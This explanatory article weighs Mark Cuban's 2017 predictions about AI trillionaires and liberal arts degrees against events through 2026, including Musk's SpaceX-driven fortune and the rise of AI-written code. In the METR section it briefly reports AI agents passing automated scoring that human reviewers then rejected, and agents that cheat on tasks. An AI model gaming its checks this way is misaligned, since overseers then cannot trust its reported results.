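# Mark Cuban's 2017 predictions about AI trillionaires and liberal arts degrees

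## What Cuban said in 2017

In 2017 the American investor Mark Cuban made a series of public predictions about artificial intelligence (AI), and people still quote two of them. He predicted that the world's first trillionaires would be people who had mastered AI. (A trillionaire has an estimated net worth of at least one trillion US dollars, most of it the market value of unsold shares.) He also predicted that within ten years a liberal arts degree would be worth more than a programming degree, because software would by then be writing software. The liberal arts are college subjects such as philosophy, English, history and foreign languages, which students take to learn general reasoning rather than to prepare for one occupation. Elon Musk became the first trillionaire in June 2026, and the ten years end in 2027, so now is a good time to test both predictions. However, people quote Cuban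 in several versions, which do not all mean the same thing.

Cuban made his fortune by selling Broadcast.com, an internet broadcasting company, to Yahoo in 1999. According to Masters of Scale's *Mark Cuban's investment strategy in the world of AI*, he bought the Dallas Mavericks basketball team in 2000, still owned it in 2017, and joined the television show Shark Tank as an investor in 2011. GeekWire put his net worth at more than $3 billion in March 2017.

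AI at that time was good at narrow tasks. Neural networks, programs that learn from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote, could label photographs and transcribe speech. In March 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. AI was worse at conversation. The marketing consultant Mark Schaefer, who attended a panel of people from Twitter, Facebook and Viber in March 2017, noted research finding that 70 percent of chatbots fell short of what customers needed or brands expected (*Mark Cuban, the first trillionaire and chatbots on the edge*, 2017). One of the better ones, for Absolut Vodka, found the user a bar and arranged a free drink and a ride home. Cuban had no product to cite when he talked about software replacing programmers, though the research system DeepCoder could assemble programs a few lines long. Google researchers published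 the transformer, the network design behind today's chatbots, in June 2017, and ChatGPT was more than five years away.

### New Orleans, 17 February

Cory Johnson of Bloomberg interviewed Cuban on Friday 17 February 2017 at the NBA All-Star Technology Summit in New Orleans. Malay Mail (2017) ran the video with Bloomberg's caption, which lists the Trump administration and the future of jobs as the subjects. Trump had promised to bring factory work back, but Cuban said, "There are no manufacturing jobs coming back," and no coal mining jobs either, as quoted by Fadden in the newspaper careers column *In Pursuit of Profession*.

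Cuban then applied the argument to programmers. He predicted "the automation of automation", in which computers would learn to write software better than people can and take over programming. Money reported him saying in the interview that coding might have been a great job a few years earlier, "but you might be out of work in five years". He expected the change to extend beyond factories and software firms. Michigan Future's *Cuban says the future is grim for workers who don't learn how* (2017) quotes his prediction from the interview that the coming five or ten years "will dwarf everything that has happened over the last 30 years".

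Johnson suggested that all this was a case for retraining adults, and Cuban disagreed. According to Business Insider's *CUBAN* (2017), Johnson offered finance and software programming as things a worker might go back and learn. Cuban dismissed finance as "the easiest thing", since a machine could take the data and turn out whatever anyone needed. He expected more demand for liberal arts graduates in ten years "than there were for programming majors and maybe even engineering", and named English, philosophy and foreign languages. Once machines produce both the data and the options, he argued, an employer needs somebody who looks at them differently, "more of a freer thinker".

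Because Cuban said "there were," his sentence compares demand for liberal arts majors in 2027 with demand for programmers in 2017 or shortly before. Fadden's column, Christendom College (a Catholic liberal arts college) and The American Genius' *Mark Cuban's prediction about future job markets* all left out those two words, so their version compares demand for the two groups in 2027. If employers stop hiring programmers by then and philosophy graduates do no better than before, the shortened sentence would be true and the original false. The reverse would hold if demand for liberal arts majors rose above the old level for programmers but demand for programmers rose even further. The American Genius worked from an article in the magazine *Inc.*, which may have omitted the words first. However, the grammar is loose because this was a live interview, and Cuban may never have intended a comparison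 with the past.

Cuban seems to have added a caveat that most retellings leave out. A post by Park Square quotes him as saying "Maybe not now" and, of liberal arts graduates, "They're gonna starve for awhile." One post is weak evidence for a quotation, but Jobs & Hire's *Liberal Arts Majors Will Be In Demand, Says Mark Cuban* (2017), relaying *Inc.*, also reported that he saw no need for liberal arts jobs yet, and the caveat fits what he said in later years. If it is genuine, poor results for philosophy graduates in the early 2020s do not count against his prediction.

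Cuban wanted the government to help workers who would lose out in the meantime by expanding programs like AmeriCorps, which pays people to do community service, and treating such work as "a real job". Fortune (2017) reported that he tweeted two days after the interview that "Automation is going to cause unemployment and we need to prepare for it". In December 2016, he had published a blog post urging Trump to make the United States a world leader in robotics, arguing that the country would otherwise depend on others for almost everything it could manufacture.

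Some early readers found the liberal arts prediction at least partly plausible. Business Insider compared it with the view of computer science and higher education experts that adaptability and communication would give workers an edge in an automated economy. Fadden asked Michael Rogers, a futurist who advises companies, about the prediction, and Rogers partly agreed. He thought people should concentrate on what computers would do badly, such as open-ended problem solving and collaboration, and that this looked "very much like a traditional liberal arts education". But he wanted the scientific method taught alongside it, and he still favored teaching children a programming language early so that they would understand the machines they would work with.

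### Austin, 12 March

Cuban made the trillionaire prediction about three weeks later at South by Southwest (SXSW), the technology, film and music festival in Austin, Texas. SXSW's *Mark Cuban & Tech Execs* (2017) lists the session for 5 to 6 p.m. on Sunday 12 March and describes its subject as how start-ups cope with government regulation, not AI. Cuban shared the stage with the moderator, Michele Skelding, and Adam Lyons, co-founder of The Zebra, a car insurance site Cuban had invested in. Reason's *At SXSW, Mark Cuban Calls Himself a Libertarian 'at Heart'* estimates that regulation and disruption took up perhaps only a quarter of the conversation. The magazine's reporter thought the real purpose was to float a Cuban run for president in 2020.

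During that hour, Cuban said that the first trillionaires would come from "somebody who masters AI and all its derivatives". *Mark Cuban Says This Is Where the World's First Trillionaires Will Emerge* (Lui, 2017), citing CNBC, gives the end of the sentence as "and applies it in ways we never thought of".

The headlines were narrower. AI Business' *Mark Cuban Predicts that the world's first trillionaire will be an AI* (2017) called the person "an AI entrepreneur", as did the caption to an infographic in Futurism's *Mark Cuban*. Business Insider's *Mark Cuban thinks the world's first trillionaire will work in artificial intelligence* (2017) gave only the person's field. Schaefer, who attended the talk, wrote the prediction down as "a person that is in the AI industry". His version comes from notes, though, and Lui and Futurism agree on the longer wording, so that is the better guide. Under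 it, a person who got rich in a different business by applying AI in a way nobody expected would qualify, whereas "AI entrepreneur" more naturally means someone whose company makes AI. Schaefer's notes also lean toward the wider reading, since the sentence just before the prediction is "Applying AI to industry knowledge will drive the innovation."

When Cuban predicted a trillionaire in 2017, Bill Gates was the richest person in the world with a little over $85 billion, according to AI Business. The first trillionaire would need nearly twelve times as much. Some people already thought Gates could get there if he lived into his mid-eighties and his fortune kept growing.

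In Austin, Cuban also returned to education and work, and Futurism has the fullest text of these remarks. "I would not want to be a CPA [certified public accountant] right now," he said. "I would rather be a philosophy major." He predicted that knowing how to think critically would become more valuable than careers that looked exciting at the time, including programming and accounting. He was comparing a skill with some occupations, whereas in New Orleans he had compared the demand for two groups of graduates.

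Cuban also told the same audience that, whatever their subject, students "not getting up to speed on deep learning, neural networks, etc." would lose out. People who quote his line about philosophy tend to leave this out. (Deep learning means neural networks with many layers, the technique behind most of the AI of the time.) The warning covered philosophy majors too, so his advice was to learn about neural networks as well as philosophy. Lahey, who reported from the room for Silicon Hills News, understood him much the same way. In her summary, he preferred philosophy and foreign languages to a mathematics degree, and the work left to humans would consist of deep learning and neural networks as well as critical thinking.

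Cuban had not changed his mind about factories. He said the administration would not solve the problem of lost jobs "by thinking they are bringing back factories", and he asked the people in the room to come up with something for the small towns that had lost them. Futurism adds that he did not think universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, was a good answer.

He also reworded his claim about the pace of change, saying the world would see more technological advances over the following ten years than over the previous 30. In July, at the Ozy Fest conference in New York, he went further, saying that the changes people had lived through with the personal computer, the internet and the iPhone were "nothing" by comparison, and that AI scared him.

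### The remark to AOL

Cuban made his most quoted prediction about degrees to AOL in 2017, not at either event. He said that within ten years a philosophy degree "will be worth more than a traditional programming degree". CNBC made the line famous the following February. UC San Diego's *Mark Cuban on Philosophy* (2018) links to CNBC's article of 20 February 2018. SMU (2018), Southern Methodist University in Dallas, posted the text a day later with his SXSW remarks about critical thinking added, so readers can easily mistake the two occasions for one.

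The subject had changed again, this time to what a degree is worth. Cuban did not say whether he meant the pay it leads to, the odds of finding a job with it, or something harder to measure. He had also narrowed the liberal arts to philosophy. The article opened with a warning about computer science degrees, although Cuban had spoken of "a traditional programming degree". Any test has to use computer science because it is the nearest category in the statistics, but Cuban could argue that by "traditional" he meant narrower training in writing code.

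Cuban explained his prediction to AOL by saying that AI "will be able to figure out itself how to automate" tasks in 10 to 15 years. But he expected philosophy to overtake programming in ten. Taken literally, the automation could arrive up to five years after the change it was supposed to cause.

East Tennessee State University (ETSU) dates the remark to 2018, which would move the deadline to 2028. But the text SMU posted dates it to 2017, so 2018 is probably the date of the news story.

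### The claims and their deadlines

Counting forward from each statement gives the following list.

| What Cuban predicted | Where and when | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| The first trillionaires will come from somebody who masters AI and finds unforeseen uses for it | SXSW, March 2017 | None given |
| Coders might be out of work | Bloomberg, February 2017 | February 2022 |
| Demand for liberal arts majors will pass the demand there was for programming majors, and maybe engineering | Bloomberg, February 2017 | February 2027 |
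| Technology will advance more in ten years than in the previous 30 | SXSW, March 2017 | March 2027 |
| A philosophy degree will be worth more than a traditional programming degree | AOL, 2017 | 2027 |
| AI will work out for itself how to automate tasks | AOL, 2017 | 2027 to 2032 |
| Factory jobs will not come back | Bloomberg and SXSW, 2017 | None given |

Some of these claims are easier to test than others. The claim about coders has the most definite date, but Cuban said only that a coder "might" be out of work, so it would be hard to call him wrong if that didn't happen. The claim about technological advances has a date but no unit of measurement, and someone who counts patents could easily reach a different answer from someone who counts changes in daily life. The trillionaire claim has no date but hardly needs one, because only one person can be first. Cuban did say "trillionaires",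 however, so a strict reader could ask for more than one. The table omits his warning to accountants because he described accounting as a career he would not want, without forecasting pay or jobs.

Cuban has since revised some of these predictions. In a later interview with Kara Swisher on the podcast Recode Decode, excerpted in CodeProject's *Mark Cuban says AI will reduce the demand for comp*, he said a coder might be out of a job "Twenty years from now", at least fifteen years later than he had told Bloomberg. He also granted that a coding major graduating that year probably had better short-term prospects than a Shakespeare expert, though somebody building an AI to imitate Shakespeare "better know Shakespeare". When he shared the 2017 video again in 2024, he recalled being "crushed" for saying that AI would replace "Entry-level programmers", as Benzinga's *Mark Cuban Reminisces About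 The Time In 2017 When He Was 'Crushed'* reported. The 2017 Bloomberg quotations do not limit the prediction to beginners. He was still predicting AI trillionaires when he told Fortune (2025) that AI "just dwarfs" everything earlier entrepreneurs had created and that it was only in its "preseason".

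## Did the first trillionaire master AI?

News sites widely repeated Cuban's trillionaire prediction in 2017 but rarely examined it. The usual alternative prediction was that Bill Gates would be first. His fortune would reach $1 trillion without AI or any new business if it grew by 10 or 11 percent a year for about 25 years. By 2024 the favorite was Elon Musk, whom the training company Informa Connect named as the person likely to get there first.

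Musk became the first trillionaire in June 2026, and his fortune grew far faster than anyone had assumed Gates's would. Bloomberg's *Elon Musk becomes world's first trillionaire after SpaceX IPO* (2026) dates his first $100 billion to 2020, so his fortune grew tenfold in about six years, or nearly 50 percent a year. More than 98 percent of his wealth is in two companies he runs, the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, according to The Straits Times' *Musk is a trillionaire again as SpaceX claws back post-IPO slump* (2026). Whether Cuban was right therefore depends on how much AI contributed to the price of those shares, and on whether Musk is "somebody who masters AI".

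### In and out of the trillion

In February 2026 SpaceX bought xAI, which Musk founded in 2023 to build AI models. xAI makes the chatbot Grok and already owned the social network X. Four months later SpaceX held its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. CBS News' *Elon Musk becomes the world's first trillionaire with SpaceX's IPO* put Musk's fortune at about $813 billion before the IPO. SpaceX priced the shares at $135, and they opened at $150 on 12 June. Bloomberg estimated that he was then worth almost $1.05 trillion.

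Musk's fortune peaked at an estimated $1.45 trillion in mid-June, but on 25 June *Elon Musk loses trillionaire status after tech sell-off erases billions from fortune* (Compton, 2026) reported that he had fallen below $1 trillion less than two weeks after reaching it. By late July he had under $700 billion and was calling himself a "(Former) Trillionaire", according to *Musk's wealth sinks as SpaceX shares slide* (Hullinger, 2026). The article traced the slump to doubts about Starship, a reusable rocket that SpaceX's plans depend on and that had repeatedly exploded.

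Musk's net worth was back up to $1.04 trillion on 5 October, after Morgan Stanley analysts called SpaceX a cheap way to invest in space and AI. Three days later it was down to $987 billion. Burleigh (2026), in *Elon Musk just lost his trillionaire status again after three days*, linked part of the fall to a report that SpaceX planned to raise $40 billion for Nvidia chips. By Forbes's separate estimate, he fell below $1 trillion on 13 October, according to *Forbes* (2026), an article by the Russian state news agency РИА Новости.

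November was worse for Musk. He had spent more than $400 million backing Republicans in the midterm elections, and the Democrats won. *'The nail that sticks out gets hammered first'* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that he lost about $113 billion in the two days after the vote, as investors worried that the new Congress would investigate him and his companies. On 3 December, RT en Español's *Musk supera con su fortuna a los tres más ricos del mundo* (2026) gave Bloomberg's figure for his fortune as $902 billion. RT is a Russian state outlet, but the Israeli site NEWSru.co.il's *BBI* (2026) also reported just over $900 billion that day. As of early December, nobody is a trillionaire by Bloomberg's count.

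None of this changes who was first, since a person only has to pass $1 trillion once. But it does show that the title has little to do with how much money Musk could spend. He agreed before the IPO not to sell any SpaceX shares until 2027, and he told the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis earlier in the year that the wealth is "not sitting in a bank account".

### How many shares Musk has

Most of Musk's estimated fortune is his SpaceX stake, valued at the day's share price, and published figures for that stake range from about 36 to 48 percent. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus of 3 June, lists 849 million Class A shares and 5,569 million Class B shares for him. The Class B figure includes 350 million options to buy shares at a low fixed price. Without the options, he has 6.07 billion of the 13.08 billion shares that exist after the IPO, or 46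 percent, and including them raises his stake to 48 percent.

Burleigh gives a much lower count of 4.76 billion shares, or 36 percent. Most of the difference seems to be about 1.3 billion restricted shares, which Musk can already vote but keeps only if he meets certain conditions. For 300 million of them, the conditions include data centers in space with 100 terawatts of capacity. Burleigh writes that her figure includes the restricted shares, but 6.07 billion minus 1.3 billion is 4.77 billion, so it probably leaves them out.

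Bloomberg's estimate also fits 4.76 billion shares better than the full 6.07 billion. SpaceX traded just under $162 on 8 October, when Bloomberg put Musk's wealth at $987 billion. At that price, 4.76 billion shares are worth about $770 billion, which leaves a plausible amount for Tesla and the options. The full 6.07 billion would be worth $983 billion, which leaves almost nothing for them.

The Next Web's *SpaceX's public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026) puts Musk's stake at 42 percent and his share of the votes at 79 percent. Those figures are from April, before the sale, and the stake doesn't exactly match any of the counts above. His share of the votes is so much larger than his stake because each Class B share carries ten votes. The June prospectus puts his voting share at 82.4 percent.

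With 4.76 billion shares, Musk gains or loses $4.76 billion for every $1 change in SpaceX's share price. On 8 October he was about $3 a share short of a trillion dollars. In December he was $98 billion short, a gap his restricted shares would cover at any price above about $75. SpaceX's market value of $1.68 trillion on 5 November implies a price of roughly $128 a share, so anyone who counted the restricted shares would probably still call him a trillionaire. Bloomberg has good reason to leave them out, though, because he may never get to keep them.

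### Where SpaceX's money came from

When Musk became a trillionaire, SpaceX's latest full-year accounts were for 2025. They treat xAI and X as if SpaceX had owned them all along, because Musk controlled all three. The AI segment covers the company's AI models, the computing capacity it rents out, and X. The table compares 2025 with the third quarter of 2026, whose results Gerut (2026) reported in October in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*.

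| Segment | Revenue, 2025 | Share | Revenue, third quarter 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space (rockets and launches) | $4.09 billion | 22% | $1.77 billion | 12% |
| Connectivity (mostly Starlink satellite internet) | $11.39 billion | 61% | $5.25 billion | 36% |
| AI | $3.20 billion | 17% | $7.56 billion | 52% |

The 2025 figures count against Cuban's prediction, because SpaceX made its money from satellite internet and lost money on AI. AI's 17 percent share of revenue is also overstated, since it includes advertising on X. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* puts the share without advertising at 6.7 percent, or about $1.25 billion. The AI segment had an operating loss of $6.4 billion, more than the $4.4 billion that Starlink earned.

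A year later AI had become the largest part of the business. The AI segment's revenue rose from $2.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $7.56 billion in the third, and SpaceX renamed it "Super Intelligence". Besides Grok and X, the segment now included Cursor, an AI coding tool that SpaceX had acquired, and computers leased to Google and Anthropic. Anthropic, whose Claude models compete directly with Grok, had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month. If it paid that in full throughout the quarter, it supplied about half of the segment's revenue.

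Most of the profit still came from satellite connectivity, which made $2.37 billion of the company's $2.79 billion operating income and left only $0.42 billion for AI and rockets together. The timing also weakens Cuban's case, because SpaceX published these results on 20 October, after both dates on which Bloomberg had Musk passing a trillion dollars. Six weeks later, he was worth less than before the results came out. They make it more plausible that Musk is becoming an AI magnate, but they don't show that he was one in June.

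### What investors were buying

A share price depends on what people expect a company to earn, so last year's revenue may be the wrong figure to look at. SpaceX wanted investors to think about AI. It claimed a total addressable market of $28.5 trillion, meaning the most revenue it could earn if it won every customer in its markets. Fortune (2026) attributes $370 billion of this to space and $1.6 trillion to connectivity. The other $26.5 trillion, or 93 percent, was for AI, and Reuters' *SpaceX conquered the stars, now eyes bigger opportunity in AI* reports that $22.7 trillion of that was for business AI. The whole claimed market was about 1,500 times what SpaceX sold in 2025.

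Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026) said SpaceX was marketing itself to investors as an AI play. Morningstar counted words in the filing and found that AI-related terms made up 47 percent of the language specific to one segment. Seven of the 12 growth strategies also concerned AI.

This is good evidence of how SpaceX presented itself to investors, but weaker evidence of what they thought they were buying. Companies tend to claim enormous addressable markets. According to Reuters, Uber claimed one of $5.7 trillion for ride-sharing when it went public in 2019. SpaceX warned in the prospectus that such estimates are "inherently uncertain and imprecise".

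SpaceX's share price suggests investors were paying for more than the existing business. WTOP News' *SpaceX stock soars in debut and makes Elon Musk the first trillionaire* (2026) gives a market value of $1.96 trillion at the opening price, about 105 times the company's 2025 revenue. A person familiar with SpaceX's finances told Reuters that valuing only the businesses investors could see would not get them close to the likely market price. But AI was only part of what SpaceX was promising, along with a lunar base, cities on other planets and a much cheaper rocket.

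The share price since then has not settled the question either. Starship's troubles drove the summer slump, which suggests that shareholders cared a lot about rockets. But SpaceX needs Starship to put AI data centers into orbit affordably, which it intends to do from 2028 at the earliest, so a failed rocket test is bad news for its AI plans too. In the clearer case of the report about Nvidia chips, the prospect of more spending on AI may have pushed the price down.

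### Would he have crossed without AI?

The $813 billion Musk had before the IPO included his stake in SpaceX, which already owned xAI, and whatever value investors placed on AI at Tesla. It is therefore not evidence that he was nearly a trillionaire without AI.

A better test is whether Musk would still have been a trillionaire without AI's contribution to SpaceX's value. At the opening price of $150 on 12 June, his fortune was a little under $50 billion above $1 trillion. That margin equals about $10 for each of his 4.76 billion SpaceX shares, or 7 percent of the price. So if AI made up more than 7 percent of SpaceX's value, he would not have been a trillionaire that day without it. AI's share was probably higher than that, since it brought in 17 percent of revenue even before the big leases appeared in the accounts, and investors already knew about the Anthropic contract from SpaceX's filing.

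A few days later, AI would have had to account for much more of SpaceX's share price to have made the difference. At the mid-June peak, Musk's fortune was $450 billion above the trillion-dollar mark, or about $95 a share. If SpaceX accounted for all of the rise since the opening, its shares were then trading near $234, and AI would have had to explain about 40 percent of that. Someone who values the segments by their 2025 revenue would conclude that he would have crossed without AI, only slightly later, while someone who takes the 93 percent in SpaceX's pitch seriously would conclude that he would not have come close. It is hard to believe that investors would have paid $1.96 trillion for rockets and satellites alone, since that is more than 500 times the $3.8 billion operating profit they made together in 2025. This weakens the case a skeptic could argue that AI was a burden because its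 segment lost money.

Tesla lowers the bar further, because some of its share price presumably rests on AI too, though nobody can say exactly how much. Besides selling cars, it is working with SpaceX on Macrohard, a system of AI agents meant to do office work on computers, and on Terafab, a chip-making project.

AI was therefore probably necessary for Musk to become a trillionaire on 12 June, but it probably was not what made him the leading candidate. Before the IPO he was already worth more than twice as much as the next richest person, Google co-founder Larry Page, who had $288 billion. If AI had added nothing to either of Musk's companies, he would most likely still have been the richest person, and the first trillion would have come later. AI thus mattered less than Cuban predicted, since he thought mastery of it would decide who became the first trillionaire.

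### Is renting out computers mastering AI?

Even if AI pushed Musk's fortune past $1 trillion, Cuban's prediction also requires him to have mastered it. But the largest known customer of his AI business pays for computers to run a rival's models.

The best argument against Cuban is that SpaceX rents servers to Anthropic, which does not amount to mastering AI. Morningstar reasons that SpaceX would hardly do this if Grok were the source of its advantage, and that the deal used capacity that would otherwise sit idle. Reuters wrote in April that Anthropic and OpenAI dominated the business AI market, from which SpaceX hoped to draw most of its $26.5 trillion. Grok did have users, but in March 2026 only about 117 million of the 550 million monthly users of Grok and X used its AI features.

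The argument in Musk's favor starts from the longer wording of Cuban's prediction, which includes "derivatives" and unforeseen uses of AI and so covers more than writing the best chatbot. Training and running large models takes enormous amounts of computing, and SpaceX seems to be unusually good at supplying it. Morningstar cites an early draft of the filing that puts the cost of the first two clusters of SpaceX's Colossus II data center at $2.7 million per megawatt, about a quarter of the industry benchmark. The company also says it was the first to build a training cluster that draws a gigawatt of power. If one of the leading AI developers chooses to pay $15 billion a year for his machines, Musk has at least mastered supplying the computing that AI needs.

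However, Morningstar's calculation that the Anthropic contract pays back the cost of the infrastructure in under a month is too optimistic. The AI segment's capital spending was $12.7 billion in 2025 and $7.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, together more than 16 months of Anthropic's payments. Not all of that went into the computers Anthropic uses, but the low cost per megawatt probably leaves out the chips.

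On balance, the stronger case is that Musk had not mastered AI by June 2026, because the leases had barely begun to appear in the accounts and Grok was losing money. He had convinced investors that he would master AI, which is different from having done it. Orbital data centers would fit Cuban's phrase about unexpected applications much better, if SpaceX ever gets them to work.

### The second trillionaire

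Musk alone cannot fully confirm a prediction about "trillionaires", and the next candidates are far from a trillion dollars. RT en Español lists Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos at $372 billion, Page at $252 billion and Google's other co-founder, Sergey Brin, at $235 billion. Together they have $43 billion less than Musk. Burleigh reports that Bezos gained $24.5 billion in the year to September 2026 and Page $16.3 billion. At that pace Bezos would need more than 25 years to reach a trillion and Page about 45. Michael Dell, who owns 40 percent of the computer maker Dell, gained around $122 billion in the same period, nearly doubling his fortune. He could reach a trillion much sooner if that growth continued, but few fortunes keep growing that fast. Burleigh doubts that many others will ever reach a trillion, if any do.

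Page or Brin would fit Cuban's wording better than Musk does. Google developed both the transformer and AlphaGo, so their case wouldn't depend on whether leasing computers counts as mastering AI. Bezos would raise much the same dispute as Musk, since he made his fortune in online retail and cloud computing.

In July 2025 Cuban described someone quite different from any of them, saying that the AI trillionaire might be "one dude in the basement". Musk was already the richest person in the world. His company spent $19.6 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026 alone, mostly to build infrastructure too large for a basement. A lone inventor could still rent computing power from a company like SpaceX, and Cuban may yet be right about the second or third trillionaire.

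## Software that writes software

Cuban's prediction about degrees concerns people who will never be near a trillion dollars, and it depends on more steps than his prediction about trillionaires. He never set out the reasoning in order, but it seems to need four premises:

1. AI will do the programming.
2. The skill of programming will therefore lose market value.
3. AI will not do the critical thinking that its output calls for.
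4. Liberal arts degrees teach that thinking better than technical degrees do.

If all four premises are true, a liberal arts degree should become worth more than a programming degree. Premises 2 and 4 depend on employers and colleges. Premises 1 and 3 are about what AI can do, and they are harder to combine than they look. Cuban's argument requires AI to replace programmers but leave critical thinking to people. Programmers spend much of their time working out what a customer wants and why something has gone wrong, so an AI that can replace them has to reason fairly well.

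### Who writes the code

AI now writes most of the new code at two leading AI companies. Google said in April 2026 that AI generated 75 percent of its new production code and that engineers then approved it. The share was 50 percent in autumn 2025, according to *AI Coding Writes 75% of Google Code but Fails Security* (Blake, 2026). At Anthropic, the share had passed 80 percent by June, according to *80% Code Used In Claude Is Written By Claude, Claims Anthopic* (Ghosh, 2026).

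These percentages measure who typed the code, which is only part of programming. An engineer who asks for a feature, rejects the first attempt and explains what was wrong with it has done some of the work, even if she types no code. At Google DeepMind, about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and AI handled the rest alone, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the Google safety report behind the article, concluded that AI was automating some parts of AI research but had not significantly accelerated the whole process.

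Anthropic's numbers also drop when they measure who directs the work. Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, according to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026). The two companies measured different things, so their figures don't show that Anthropic is twice as automated as Google.

In November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave AI more credit. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. That is hard to reconcile with the October report, which is probably the better guide because it gives figures. But the two accounts differ on how much AI speeds up research, and Cuban's first premise requires only that AI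 do the programming.

Somebody also has to check the code. Blake cites a 2025 report by the security company Veracode, which found that AI-generated code passed security checks only 55 percent of the time. Veracode was describing AI-generated code in general, although the headline makes this sound like a finding about Google.

### How long a task AI can finish

METR, a group that evaluates AI models, measures programming ability by the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete. It pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an agent and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The agent's "50% time horizon" is the task length at which that chance is one half. A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and the agent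 usually finishes them much faster.

The horizon grew from two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, to nearly two hours for o3 and about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to a review of METR's work on the blog emptysqua.re. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* also gives 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 61 hours, citing METR's risk report of May 2026. But an employer would probably want better than even odds of success, and at 80 percent reliability the figure falls to about an hour and a half. METR thought the companies' unreleased models could probably manage at least 16 hours at even odds and three or four hours at 80 percent.

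METR last updated *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* in May, when it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Google and OpenAI have released stronger models since, so 12 hours is probably an underestimate for the end of the year.

But METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. Each is self-contained and has a result that a computer can score, and the human times are those of someone new to the project. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole. Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16 percent of the runs that the automatic scoring had passed. This fits DeepMind's 88 percent fairly well, since an agent that can write a day's worth of code may still need a person to explain the job and notice when it has cheated.

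### The direction and the date

Cuban's "automation of automation" is now ordinary practice at the companies that build AI. AI writes most of the code there but makes a smaller share of the decisions, so his first premise is largely, but not yet completely, true.

Cuban's five-year timing was wrong. The five years ended in February 2022, and even around the launch of ChatGPT late that year, the top models could handle only tasks that took people about 30 seconds, according to AI Directory. No company could have replaced a programmer with those models. Google did not reach 50 percent AI-written code until more than eight years after the interview. But once the change came, it was very fast. The length of the tasks AI could handle grew from 30 seconds to 12 hours, between ten and eleven doublings, in a little over three years.

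Cuban's remark to AOL about AI automating tasks by itself implies dates of 2027 to 2032, which have held up much better. According to emptysqua.re's reading of METR's trend line, AI will succeed half the time at month-long tasks sometime between 2027 and 2031. Cuban later guessed that it would take twenty years for coders to lose their jobs. That now looks too slow as a forecast of the technology, regardless of what happens to the jobs.

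### What the 2017 picture left out

Cuban's third premise came from his description to Bloomberg of machines that supply data and options for people to interpret. Many people thought the same way at the time. The magazine GOOD, covering the interview, cited a 2013 Oxford study in which Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated a 99 percent chance of computerization for at least a dozen occupations, including telemarketing, data entry and tax preparation. Studying English made sense if computers were going to take over routine work with numbers.

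The programs that learned to write software were language models, which developers train to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. That text includes computer code along with novels, court rulings, news and arguments about ethics. A model that learns to write a program this way also learns to translate a letter, summarize a book and argue either side of a case. The same models can therefore do both programming and humanities work, although Cuban expected AI to reach programming first and leave the humanities alone.

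Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Working with AI*, tried to measure which occupations this affects. The Microsoft researchers analyzed about 200,000 anonymous American conversations with the company's Bing Copilot chatbot from January to September 2024. Half were a representative sample, and users had given the other half a thumbs up or thumbs down. For each conversation, an AI model separately matched what the user wanted and what the chatbot did to a government list of 332 work activities, such as editing documents.

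An occupation's score depends on how many of its activities turn up regularly in the conversations, how often the chatbot completed the task, and how often it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity. If it completed an activity 80 percent of the time and had that wider ability in half the cases, the activity would add 0.4 times its importance in the job. The researchers warn that the scores are better for comparing occupations than as absolute measures. These are the averages for some of the groups that matter here:

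| Occupational group | Score |
|---|---|
| Media and communication workers, including writers and translators | 0.38 |
| College and university teachers | 0.31 |
| Computer occupations | 0.29 |
| Social scientists, including historians | 0.26 |
| Librarians, curators and archivists | 0.25 |
| Engineers | 0.22 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.17 |

Media and communication workers had the highest score of any group, and translators and writers were among the top individual occupations. Historians are a small part of their group, so its score of 0.26 is weak evidence about them in particular. The chatbot did best at writing, explaining and communicating and worse at analyzing data, which is close to the opposite of the division of labor Cuban described. Tomlinson and colleagues also found that people in media occupations were relatively likely to hand whole tasks to AI, while people in computer occupations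 were more likely to use it as an aid.

That last finding is probably out of date, because the conversations predate the agents that now write most of Google's code. Programmers may also have been using other tools, since Bing Copilot was a free consumer chatbot. The study therefore does not show that writers are more exposed than programmers today. A high score also does not mean that jobs will disappear. The researchers give the example of cash machines, which took over a core task of bank tellers but made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and employed more tellers. The study does show that studying the humanities did not keep people's work out of AI's reach, even in 2024.

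### Forecasting as a test of judgment

Someone who agrees with Cuban could answer that writing well is different from thinking well. Forecasting is a useful test of thinking because style doesn't affect the score. A forecaster gives a probability for a future event, such as an election result, and is scored against what happens. Forecasting well requires weighing unreliable sources and changing one's mind at the right time, which is much of what history and philosophy departments hope to teach.

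Alexander explains in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) that an AI forecaster is usually an ordinary language model inside a program that leads it through a long research process. The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that the best models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. A year later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he said that they were now close. He has an interest in the matter because he works with a company that makes AI forecasters, but contest results support his view. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. No AI had won it before, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026).

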